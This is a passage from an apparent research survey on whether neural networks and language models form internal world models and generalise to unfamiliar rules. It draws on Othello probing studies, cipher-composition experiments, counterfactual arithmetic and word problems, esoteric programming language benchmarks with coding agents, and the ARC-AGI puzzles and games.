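Linear probes had failed because researchers trained them to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the random-games network instead records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer, compared with 75% for the black and white labels.

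Suppose one activation is +1 when a square holds a disc of the player to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. On Black's turns, +1 means a black disc, but on White's turns it means a white one. A linear probe for black discs gives this activation the same weight on every turn, so a weight that is right for Black's turns is wrong for White's. Adding whose turn it is as another input doesn't help, because a weighted sum can't use one input to reverse the weight of another.

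The simpler probe removes most of the doubt about the original one and makes editing easier. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. The predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the original method. When they erased a disc in the same way, the average was 0.02.

Researchers have worked out part of how the network constructs the board. In the first layer, components called attention heads copy information about which squares the players have used, and this is enough to tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads use only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's. Later layers record which discs have just changed colour.

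### The same test on seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same two collections of games. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2 million games, the error rates were still between about 8% and 17%. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of 22% to 37% for the models trained on all the championship games.

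Some of the models had been pretrained on ordinary text, so this is one of the few Othello experiments directly relevant to language models. Pretraining gave no consistent advantage. After training on the championship games, GPT-2 chose illegal moves 13.6% of the time with pretraining and 5.6% without it. Mistral chose them 3.3% of the time with pretraining and 4.2% without it.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal features and found them similar after a linear transformation. They call their results considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided, but this comparison looks weaker. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Two models could also share features that have little to do with the board, such as how many moves the players have made.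 Editing the features would have shown whether the models used them.

### Several games in one network

A network trained on text from the web must handle many systems of rules at once. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied a small version of this problem by training transformers on pairs of games that use the same board.

| Game | How it differs from ordinary Othello |
|---|---|
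| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost trapped discs change colour |
| DelFlank | The starting position is different, players may move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear |
| Iago | The rules are the same, but the names of the squares are scrambled |

The networks used mostly the same board representation across games. When Chawla and colleagues used the probe for ordinary Othello to edit the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank, the predicted moves changed almost as reliably as with that game's own probe. In the network that had learned Iago, the representations of the two games had a similarity of only 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after a rotation to align them, compared with 0.68 for random representations. The network had therefore learned the same structure for both games even though their tokens meant different squares.

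The networks kept separate information about where the two games' rules conflict. The same list of moves can lead to different boards in ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, and many lists could come from either game. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers marks the squares on which the two boards differ and influences which rules the network applies. Before steering, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game. Steering these components towards ordinary Othello raised that share to 68%, and steering them towards NoMidFlip reduced it to 1%.

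With DelFlank, the network discarded much of the information about the DelFlank board. DelFlank allows so many more games that only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. A longer list of moves that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such lists, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%.

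This strategy predicts the training data well, but it would be a handicap for continuing one of these rare lists under DelFlank's rules. Steering the early layers towards DelFlank raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board only to 77%. The network had learned both sets of rules, so the problem was that maintaining the DelFlank board in this situation would barely have improved its predictions during training.

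### A bag of heuristics

A different objection is that the network assembles its board from many heuristics, narrow rules that each cover only some positions. An invented example is "if Black has just played C4, D4 was white and E4 is black, then D4 is now black". In their study of planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, as evidence that the network relies on such rules instead of a coherent world model.

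Many rules like this could add up to a nearly perfect board, so the objection doesn't contradict the probes. It concerns how the network computes the board, while the probes and edits test whether the board is there and has an effect. The network can't update the board after each move because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, this would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and the network has eight. Narrow rules are still a risk in new situations, because the network could compute a wrong board for a position that none of them covers, even though the rules of Othello apply there too.

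Nanda and colleagues found signs of a shortcut themselves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where a probe could read the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so simpler facts, such as which squares are empty and what surrounds them, may be enough to predict the moves. But editing the network's representation of the board in late positions changed its predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

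### Random games and championship games

In their taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks for compression and distinction. Compression means that a network allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and distinction means that it separates different boards correctly. They also forced random detours on the networks.

| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
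|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Games legal throughout, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Detours on 1% of moves | 99% | 66% |
| Detours on 10% of moves | 97% | 5% |
| Detours on 50% of moves | 99% | 1% |

The network trained on random games passes every test. Probes also found the most accurate board in this network, so here the evidence from activations and behaviour agrees.

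The championship network breaks down after very few detours. If 1% of moves are detours, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one, so a failure rate of 34% means that roughly three-quarters of those games failed. The network's perfect score without detours overstates its accuracy, because its top choice was illegal in 5% of positions from unseen championship games. When it chooses all the moves itself, it probably stays on sequences of moves that it predicts well.

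The compression score of zero may exaggerate the problem. Even an ideal predictor of human games could fail this test, because the order of moves contains information about the players. Suppose two lists of moves lead to the same board, but the second is more typical of weak players. A poor but legal move is then more likely after the second list. If its probability is above the test's threshold only after the second list, the pair fails. The detour test is better evidence because it counts only illegal moves.

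Coverage explains much of the difference between the networks, as it did for taxi routes. Random games contain many kinds of bad moves, while expert players avoid most of the moves that the rules allow, so a random detour takes the championship network to boards unlike those in its training data. The random-games network was also trained on about 180 times as many games, and variety without quantity probably isn't enough. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models trained on 200,000 random games still chose illegal moves between 14% and 45% of the time. The most useful missing test would force detours on a network trained on about 100,000 random games.

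### Different boards with the same legal moves

The detours gave the networks new positions but kept the same task. To test new tasks, Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games. They then applied their inductive bias probe, fine-tuning each network on small tasks with 100 lists of moves and a random label for every board.

The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so training on 20 million games gave the first transformer no advantage on this measure. In the other four types of network, training on Othello raised the first score and lowered the second.

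The researchers then looked for what the networks relied on instead. All five types were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the whole board, the predicted board often had some wrong squares but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

The top row of an Othello board shows how this can happen. Suppose the player to move holds the first square, the opponent holds the next two, and the rest are empty. The fourth square is a legal move because it traps two discs. If the player also held the second square, the fourth would still be legal, but it would trap only one disc.

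Next-token prediction does little to make a network distinguish such boards. In the random games every legal move is equally likely, so the best prediction is the same for both boards. If there are eight legal moves, the lowest possible average penalty is ln 8, or about 2.08, whether or not the network distinguishes the boards. The second square may matter later, when a move along its column becomes possible, but a transformer can then work out who holds the square from the whole list of moves.

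### A usable board that a new task doesn't use

This supports the explanation based on the training objective, but the objective can't have removed the rest of the board entirely, because probes can read nearly every square from the activations. Editing those activations also shows that later layers use the board to predict moves. The fine-tuning results don't contradict this, because they measure which information a network comes to rely on when it learns a new task from 100 examples. A list of legal moves may be easier to pick up than the full board.

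One possible reason is that the last layer has to turn the board into predictions of the next move, and may lose some information about the board. In Li and colleagues' random-games network, the more powerful probe misread 1.7% of squares in the second-to-last layer and 4.6% in the last. If a new task is learned mainly from the last layer, the legal moves would be easier to use than the board.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the inductive bias result. Vafa and colleagues used their own networks, and none of these studies applies both the edits and the inductive bias probe to the same network. Their paper gives the networks' rate of legal predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, while the original random-games network reached 99.99%. Their test inputs were also narrow, coming from 210 orderings of the first ten moves that all lead to the same board. Internò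 and colleagues objected that fine-tuning in the orbit test can overwrite the knowledge the test is supposed to measure, and the same problem could apply here.

The result still matters for reusing a network, because networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also did better on three more natural tasks that Vafa and colleagues set, such as predicting which colour has more discs. The random-games network's success with detours and impossible boards is therefore good evidence that it can predict legal moves in new positions, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to answer a new kind of question about them.

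### Illegal moves in chess

General-purpose language models learn about chess from game records and commentary scattered through other text. *LLMs aren't world models* (2025), an essay by a software developer, argues that they don't learn to track the board at all, because knowing where the pieces are would help a model predict text "very marginally, if at all". The developer deliberately played weak moves that a model would seldom have seen, and by about move 10 the model tried to move a knight that wasn't there. In another game, shortly before the essay appeared in August 2025, a model lost track of the position by move 9.

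Networks trained on chess games are evidence against that explanation as a general claim about next-token prediction. According to Li and colleagues, Toshniwal and colleagues found in 2021 that such networks predict legal moves with high accuracy and appear to track the board. Chawla and colleagues cite 2024 work by Karvonen that found board representations in chess-playing models similar to those in Othello models.

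The essay's explanation may still be right about models trained on the whole web. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and a network that doesn't track the board spreads its probability evenly over 120 plausible ones. Tracking the board would give a large reduction in its penalty, ln 4 or about 1.39 per move. But if only one token in 100,000 is a chess move, the average penalty over all the training text falls by only about 0.000014.

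The championship Othello network also supports the reply to Marcus that illegal moves don't show that a network lacks an internal model of the board. Its top choice is illegal 5% of the time, yet a probe reads over 90% of the squares correctly. Playing weak moves against a language model is similar to forcing detours on the Othello network. If most of the recorded games in the language model's training data come from competent players, weak moves soon lead to unfamiliar positions.

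This essay and Marcus's, which describes an attempt to move a queen over a knight, cover only a few games against models from 2025 or earlier. That is too few to show how often those models make illegal moves, let alone how often 2026 models do. This essay acknowledges that a model may stop failing on the essay's examples, and mentions that the developer might have given it a chess program or trained it on similar questions.

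According to the essay, it is doubtful that anyone can quantify how much of the world language models have learned to represent, but illegal chess moves are easy to count. A good test would count them by move number, in games that follow common openings and in games that leave them early, without giving the model access to a chess program. It would also repeat the games with the full position written out before each move. If the illegal moves then disappeared, the model could apply the rules but had been losing track of the pieces. If they continued, it couldn't reliably apply the rules even to a position in its prompt.

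## Ciphers, arithmetic and word problems with one rule changed

An unusual game of chess tests a model on new positions under familiar rules. Researchers can also keep the material familiar and change one rule. If a model has learned how a cipher or a sum works, a small change should have little effect on its accuracy, which should fall if the model has mostly learned what the usual version looks like.

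The most tightly controlled test of this kind comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained networks from scratch on their cipher language, where F1 shifts each letter 13 places and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each training example gave a string, two operations to apply in order, the string after the first operation as a written reasoning step, and the answer. For APPLE, the four possible requests work like this:

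| Request | Written step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| F1 then F2 | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| F2 then F1 | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| F1 then F1 | NCCYR | APPLE |
| F2 then F2 | PPLEA | PLEAP |

### New combinations of known operations

The networks scored 100% on combinations of operations they had trained on and 0% whenever the test included an operation missing from training. They could not have worked out the missing operation, so the tests that recombined known operations are more informative.

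| Trained on | Tested on | Written step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 then F1; F1 then F2; F2 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 then F2; F2 then F1; F2 then F2 | F1 then F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 then F2 | F2 then F1 | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the networks performed the first operation perfectly but then applied the wrong second operation. Zhao and colleagues show a similar failure by a network trained only on F1 followed by F2. When asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 instead of F1 again and answered HFCU.

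Even the 0.01% is probably a coincidence. There are 456,976 four-letter strings, and for 26 of them, such as ANAN and BOBO, the two operations give the same result. A network that always did the wrong second operation would therefore be right on 0.006% of strings, which rounds to 0.01%.

The last row shows the opposite pattern. The steps are wrong, but the answers are right because the order of F1 and F2 doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues call this reasoning unfaithful, but the written steps may describe exactly what the network did, which was to apply F1 first as it always had. The steps don't match the request, which is a different fault from misreporting the computation.

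### Are two operations enough to teach composition?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought cannot generalise to new combinations of operations, even when the model has learned each operation well. The obvious objection is that they used only two operations, which is too few to teach a network what a combination is.

In the second row of the table, every training example that starts with F1 continues with F2, so a network can ignore the second instruction after F1, apply F2, and never make a mistake in training. Two rules fit the training data, "follow the second instruction" and "after F1, always apply F2", and the networks learned the second. They had to read the second instruction after F2, so a learner with a stronger bias towards general rules might have also read it after F1. But with only two operations, leaving out any one combination creates this shortcut. With ten operations,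 nine combinations with the same first operation would remain, and the shortcut would fail on most of them.

Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, F3, which reverses the string, but each network still trained on only two operations. When they left F2 then F2 out of training, the networks got 10% of answers right, and when they left out F3 then F3, 9%. The shortcut would give about 4% by coincidence, so the networks may occasionally have followed the instruction. A network trained only on F2 then F3 got 0% when the order was reversed. The order changes the answer, since APPLE becomes AELPP one way and LPPAE the other, but a network trained on only one order can get its training examples right without using the instructions.

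So the experiment shows that networks trained on very uniform data learn very narrow rules, but training on more varied data might still teach composition.

### New lengths, letters and formats

The same problem affects the tests of length. Networks trained only on four-letter strings got no exact matches on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ and asked for F1 then F2, one produced the four-letter string TYYV instead of TYYDV. Networks trained with a fixed number of operations also failed on any other number. Packing the training text into segments of varying length improved the results on new string lengths, as the coverage explanation predicts.

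New letters were just as hard. When asked to apply F2 to NNNQ, a network trained only on strings of the letters A to M produced AACE as its first step, although F2 moves a letter to the end whichever letter it is.

For the format tests, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the request. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, and changes to the string or the operations lowered it more than changes elsewhere. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because the right answer is unclear when an unknown symbol replaces a letter.

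### The effect of a few extra examples

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned networks on data that included a small number of examples of the missing combination. About 0.015% of the data, or 150 examples in a million, was enough for the networks to learn it quickly.

They describe this as a patch that slightly enlarges the set of familiar cases without giving the model any abstract reasoning. The result fits at least as well with another reading, that the model could already perform both operations and needed only a little evidence that the second instruction mattered. A few hundred examples cannot cover 456,976 strings, so the model must have applied the new combination to many strings without having practised it on them.

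Fine-tuning helped less with unfamiliar strings. Performance recovered quickly when the fine-tuning examples were close to the test strings, but stayed low when they were three edits away.

These results support the coverage explanation. The training objective stayed the same, the text contained everything needed to work out the answer, and a tiny change in the data turned near-total failure into success.

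### Fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models

To see whether this applies to real language models, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same ciphers. Both models had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
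| At least one unknown operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% noise in the request | 32% | 10% |
| 30% noise in the request | 1% | 0.2% |

Pretraining evidently didn't prevent the failures, but the fine-tuning was heavy. It ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one narrow kind, and these allowed the same shortcuts as before. F1 and F2 were also arbitrary labels whose meaning the models could learn only from those examples. The results are a good reason to be wary of narrow fine-tuning, but they don't show what a model does when a user explains both operations in plain English.

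### Common ciphers and likely sentences

Researchers have tested deployed models in that more natural way since 2023. Zhao and colleagues' F1 operation is rot-13, a real cipher that internet forums have long used to hide spoilers and the answers to jokes. Rot-2, which moves each letter two places, is no harder in principle but much rarer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did better on rot-13 than on rot-2.

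That comparison has a flaw, because shifting a letter thirteen places forward or thirteen places back gives the same letter. A model that confuses encoding with decoding therefore still gets rot-13 right but gets rot-2 wrong. The second finding avoids this flaw by keeping the cipher fixed. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely.

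This is odd, because a cipher has exactly one right answer. Write x for the coded text and y for a possible answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

For a perfect decoder, P(x|y) is zero for every answer except the right one, so it doesn't matter how common each sentence is. But suppose a model decodes imprecisely, and its P(x|y) is only 8 times as high for the right sentence as for a similar wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary writing, the model will favour it by 2.5 to 1. If more precise decoding raised the first ratio from 8 to 1,000, the model would favour the right sentence by 50 to 1.

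The probability of the coded input had a weaker effect than the probability of the answer, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. The difference between the two ciphers fits the coverage explanation. The preference for likely answers is closer to the objective explanation, because a network trained to predict text learns which sentences are common whether or not this helps with a cipher. More accurate decoding should reduce that preference but not remove its cause.

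*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* reports a 2024 retest by McCoy and colleagues using OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The model did much better than earlier ones, particularly on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It was still more accurate when the answer was likely or the task was common.

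### Addition in base 9

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied the idea to eleven tasks, each with a standard version and one that changed an assumption. In base-9 addition, for example, nine is written "10", so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, or a chess board with the knights' and bishops' starting squares swapped. Separate questions checked whether a model had understood the change.

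GPT-4 and the other models of that year could do some of the altered tasks, but substantially and consistently worse than the standard ones. Although the partial success suggests that the models weren't relying purely on memorisation, the gap suggests that much of their ability came from training on the standard version.

The size of such a gap is hard to interpret because errors compound across steps. Adding two-digit numbers in base 9 takes about three steps: adding the right-hand digits, carrying, and adding the left-hand digits. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get only 73% of the sums right. Such a model has the correct procedure but applies it unreliably, perhaps because the familiar fact that 7 + 2 is 9 interferes. A model that has no general procedure and recalls a mixture of right and wrong sums could get the same score.

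### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, made smaller changes. It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The models generally scored lower on the new versions than on the originals.

This comparison is statistically weak for strong models. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 problems will typically fall anywhere from 84% to 96%. Averaging over 50 versions makes the score on altered problems more precise, but the score on the originals still comes from one set of 100, so a drop of two or three points could easily be chance. Finding a drop in many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants,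 every model would do worse on the variants. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

Contamination may explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues, cited in *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), tested models on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower than on GSM8K.

In another part of GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, a drop too large to be chance. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's were smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

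In most school problems every number is meant to be used, so using the five follows a habit that is usually sensible but wrong here. This fits both the coverage and the objective explanations. It is less clear that the mistake reflects a poor understanding of fruit, because a model could know that small kiwis still count and have misjudged what the question required.

### Programs in obscure languages

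A harder version of the same test keeps the problem but changes nearly every rule for expressing the solution. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list, and asked models to solve them in five esoteric programming languages, invented as jokes or challenges.

Brainfuck has eight commands, including ones that move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one. The program `+++>++[<+>-]<` puts 3 in the first cell and 2 in the second, then moves the 2 across one unit at a time to make 5. The language has no variables or functions, and to print a number such as 12, a program must work out each decimal digit separately. Befunge-98 programs run in four directions across a grid. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays.

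The top models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, with full documentation in the prompt, the best score by any of the five models tested was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 at its highest reasoning setting with up to five rounds of feedback. In these languages, no model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter, and none solved any in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

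Sharma and Chopra write that the test cases never entered the prompt, but their feedback template includes each test's input and expected output. Such detailed feedback makes the low scores more striking.

### Rare languages or difficult ones

Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures mainly to the scarcity of code in these languages. In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 repositories tagged as Python, but only 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare.

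But these languages are also difficult by design, so a low score could be due to difficulty, unfamiliarity or both. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that they remain accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. Neither point settles the matter, because an olympiad proof and a long Brainfuck program are hard in different ways, and Rust, unlike Brainfuck, has named variables and functions. Sharma and Chopra accept that a causal claim would require varying the amount of training on an invented language of fixed complexity.

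Their own repository counts also fit the scarcity explanation poorly. They report that models write valid code that does the wrong thing in the relatively common languages, and code that doesn't run at all in the rarest. They class Whitespace among the rarest and Befunge-98 among the more common, although Whitespace has more repositories. The best score was also higher in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many repositories as Befunge-98.

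Similarity to a known language seems to matter too. *EsoLang-Bench* contrasts its results with *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper that tested four other languages. In that paper, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language close to Python.

### The same problems with tools

Three months later, most of the gap had disappeared for the best systems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them edit files and run programs. The study covered all the languages except Unlambda. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order, kept its files from one problem to the next, and could test its programs as often as it liked. It had three submissions per problem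 and was told only how many of the six hidden tests each submission passed.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Four obscure languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 78.2% | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 82.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 81.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.2% | 24.7% |
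| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 83.9% | 11.3% |

The two middle columns are mainstream coding benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score nearly the same on both, but Opus solved almost eight times as many problems in the obscure languages. Good results on familiar material were therefore a poor predictor of results on unfamiliar material, and the weaker agents still did far worse there.

Scores in the programming language Whitespace changed most. GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100%, and even Kimi K2.5 reached 31%. Sharma and Chopra had concluded from the earlier scores of 0% that the models had not absorbed the language's syntax. The later scores suggest that much of the difficulty came from writing a long invisible program directly in a reply, where models kept adding visible characters.

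### How the best agents did it

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 and Opus often avoided writing the language themselves. Without being told to, they wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, then ran the result and corrected the Python. In one session, Opus wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand to add two integers, and it failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.

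Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by forbidding generators while leaving the other tools in place. For Brainfuck, the two studies together give the following scores:

| Conditions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5% | Not tested |
| Up to five rounds of feedback | 6.2% | Not tested |
| Agent with tools, no generators | 36% | 34% |
| Agent with tools and generators | 99% | 80% |

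The agents needed a familiar language for their generators, but JavaScript and Rust also worked with little loss. The exception was Opus, which dropped from 64 problems to 55 when it used Rust.

Tools therefore account for most of the improvement, but the agents still needed a correct understanding of Brainfuck, because a generator works only if the commands it writes move along the memory cells as intended. Python's named variables then keep track of which cell holds what, so the model doesn't have to do so over thousands of symbols. The models seem to have learned the rules better than their unaided performance suggested, like the random-walk taxi network, which had a good map but lost track of its position on long routes.

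When Sharma and colleagues described the strategy in words to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its Brainfuck score stayed at 12 problems out of 80. When they gave it a small library of helper code that contained no solutions, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library, but Haiku solved only 7 even with the library. Allowing more test runs helped Opus but not Haiku.

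Access to tools doesn't guarantee success. In an earlier result on the EsoLang-Bench project page, the coding agent Codex scored only 13.8% in Brainfuck, even though it had interpreters to run its programs. The later study used Codex as the harness for GPT-5.4 and got 99%, but its rules were different, so the model may not account for all of the improvement.

The leading agents have also had an unknown amount of reinforcement learning, so none of this is clean evidence about next-token prediction. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the agents' training data, so they claim only that the languages are rare compared with mainstream ones, not that they are formally out-of-distribution.

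By June 2026, the best agents with tools had nearly closed the gap between Python and these languages on short problems. Without tools, the gap was still close to 90 points in March. Long chains of reasoning also remained difficult. Sharma and Chopra cite *ConvexBench* (2026), which asks models whether a mathematical function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. Leading models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was nearly perfect with two nested functions but about 0.2 with a hundred. The difficulty has partly moved from handling a changed rule to applying rules many times without losing track.

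### Whether people show the same gap

People also find altered rules harder. Most adults would be slower at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10 and would make more mistakes if rushed. Models should be compared with people who have enough time and a clear statement of the rule.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles. A typical puzzle asks what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". The altered version used a reordered alphabet. People did well on both versions, but the models did much worse with the reordered alphabet.

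Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require careful counting through an unfamiliar sequence, and that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code. People had similar help, since they could count along the printed alphabet with a finger. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which aids people and the model may use.

Sharma and Chopra report no human baseline for the obscure languages, but they say that one of them wrote working solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation the models received. That author could run each attempt in an interpreter and fix it until it passed. These conditions are much closer to those of the June study, where the best agents succeeded, than to those of the March study, where every model failed.

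## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games built to be unfamiliar

Low scores in obscure programming languages could reflect either unfamiliarity or difficulty. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, tried to separate the two by writing puzzles that would be new to any program but easy for people. His 2019 collection grew into ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), a series of benchmarks that the ARC Prize Foundation now maintains. The highest-scoring models learned from more than text, so their results are good evidence of how such models handle new rules but weak evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

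### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or more training data. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. He defines intelligence instead as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is high when a system becomes good at unfamiliar tasks with little prior knowledge or experience. Apart from some weights, the definition averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

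$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system has already seen. If one system needs three examples to become as good at a puzzle as another does after three million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

All these quantities depend on the length of the shortest program for a task, which nobody can calculate in general. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute that limits experience to a few examples and prior knowledge to basic ideas people seem to have from a very early age, such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

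*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is the only one. That dispute hardly matters for out-of-distribution generalisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more relevant objection that ARC-AGI may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, since a model could become good at the whole class through practice.

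### A grid puzzle in words

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Models receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. An invented example has three pairs:

1. A black grid contains a closed green square with one red cell inside it. In the output, the whole inside of the square is red.
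2. A black grid contains a closed green rectangle with one blue cell inside it. In the output, the whole inside of the rectangle is blue.
3. A black grid contains a green square with a gap in one side and one yellow cell inside it. In the output, every black cell in the grid has turned yellow.

After the first pair, the rule could be "fill the shape with red". The second pair rules that out but allows "fill the shape with the colour of the cell inside it". The third suggests instead that colour spreads through black cells until green stops it.

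The test grid is 8 by 8 and contains a closed green square, four cells wide, with a purple cell outside it. None of the examples had a coloured cell outside a closed shape, but the rule still gives an answer. The output has 48 purple cells, 12 green ones, and 4 black ones that the purple can't reach. An answer counts as correct only if all 64 cells are right.

A puzzle like this is a fair test of whether a solver can learn a new rule, because the examples show the rule. ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private to stop developers from training on the answers. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which has a small risk of leaking because the puzzles pass through the developers' servers. It uses a "fully private" set for its competitions.

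### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A puzzle might require the solver to apply several rules in sequence or to infer what symbols mean. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

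ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as door keys. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

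ARC Prize also tried to make the games different from one another. It checked whether one program could solve two games in no more than half the combined length of their separate solutions. If each game needed a 400-line program, for example, and one 400-line program could solve both, the games were probably too similar.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules, so that practice on the public set would help less.

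### Human testers and the scoring formula

To get a human baseline, ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

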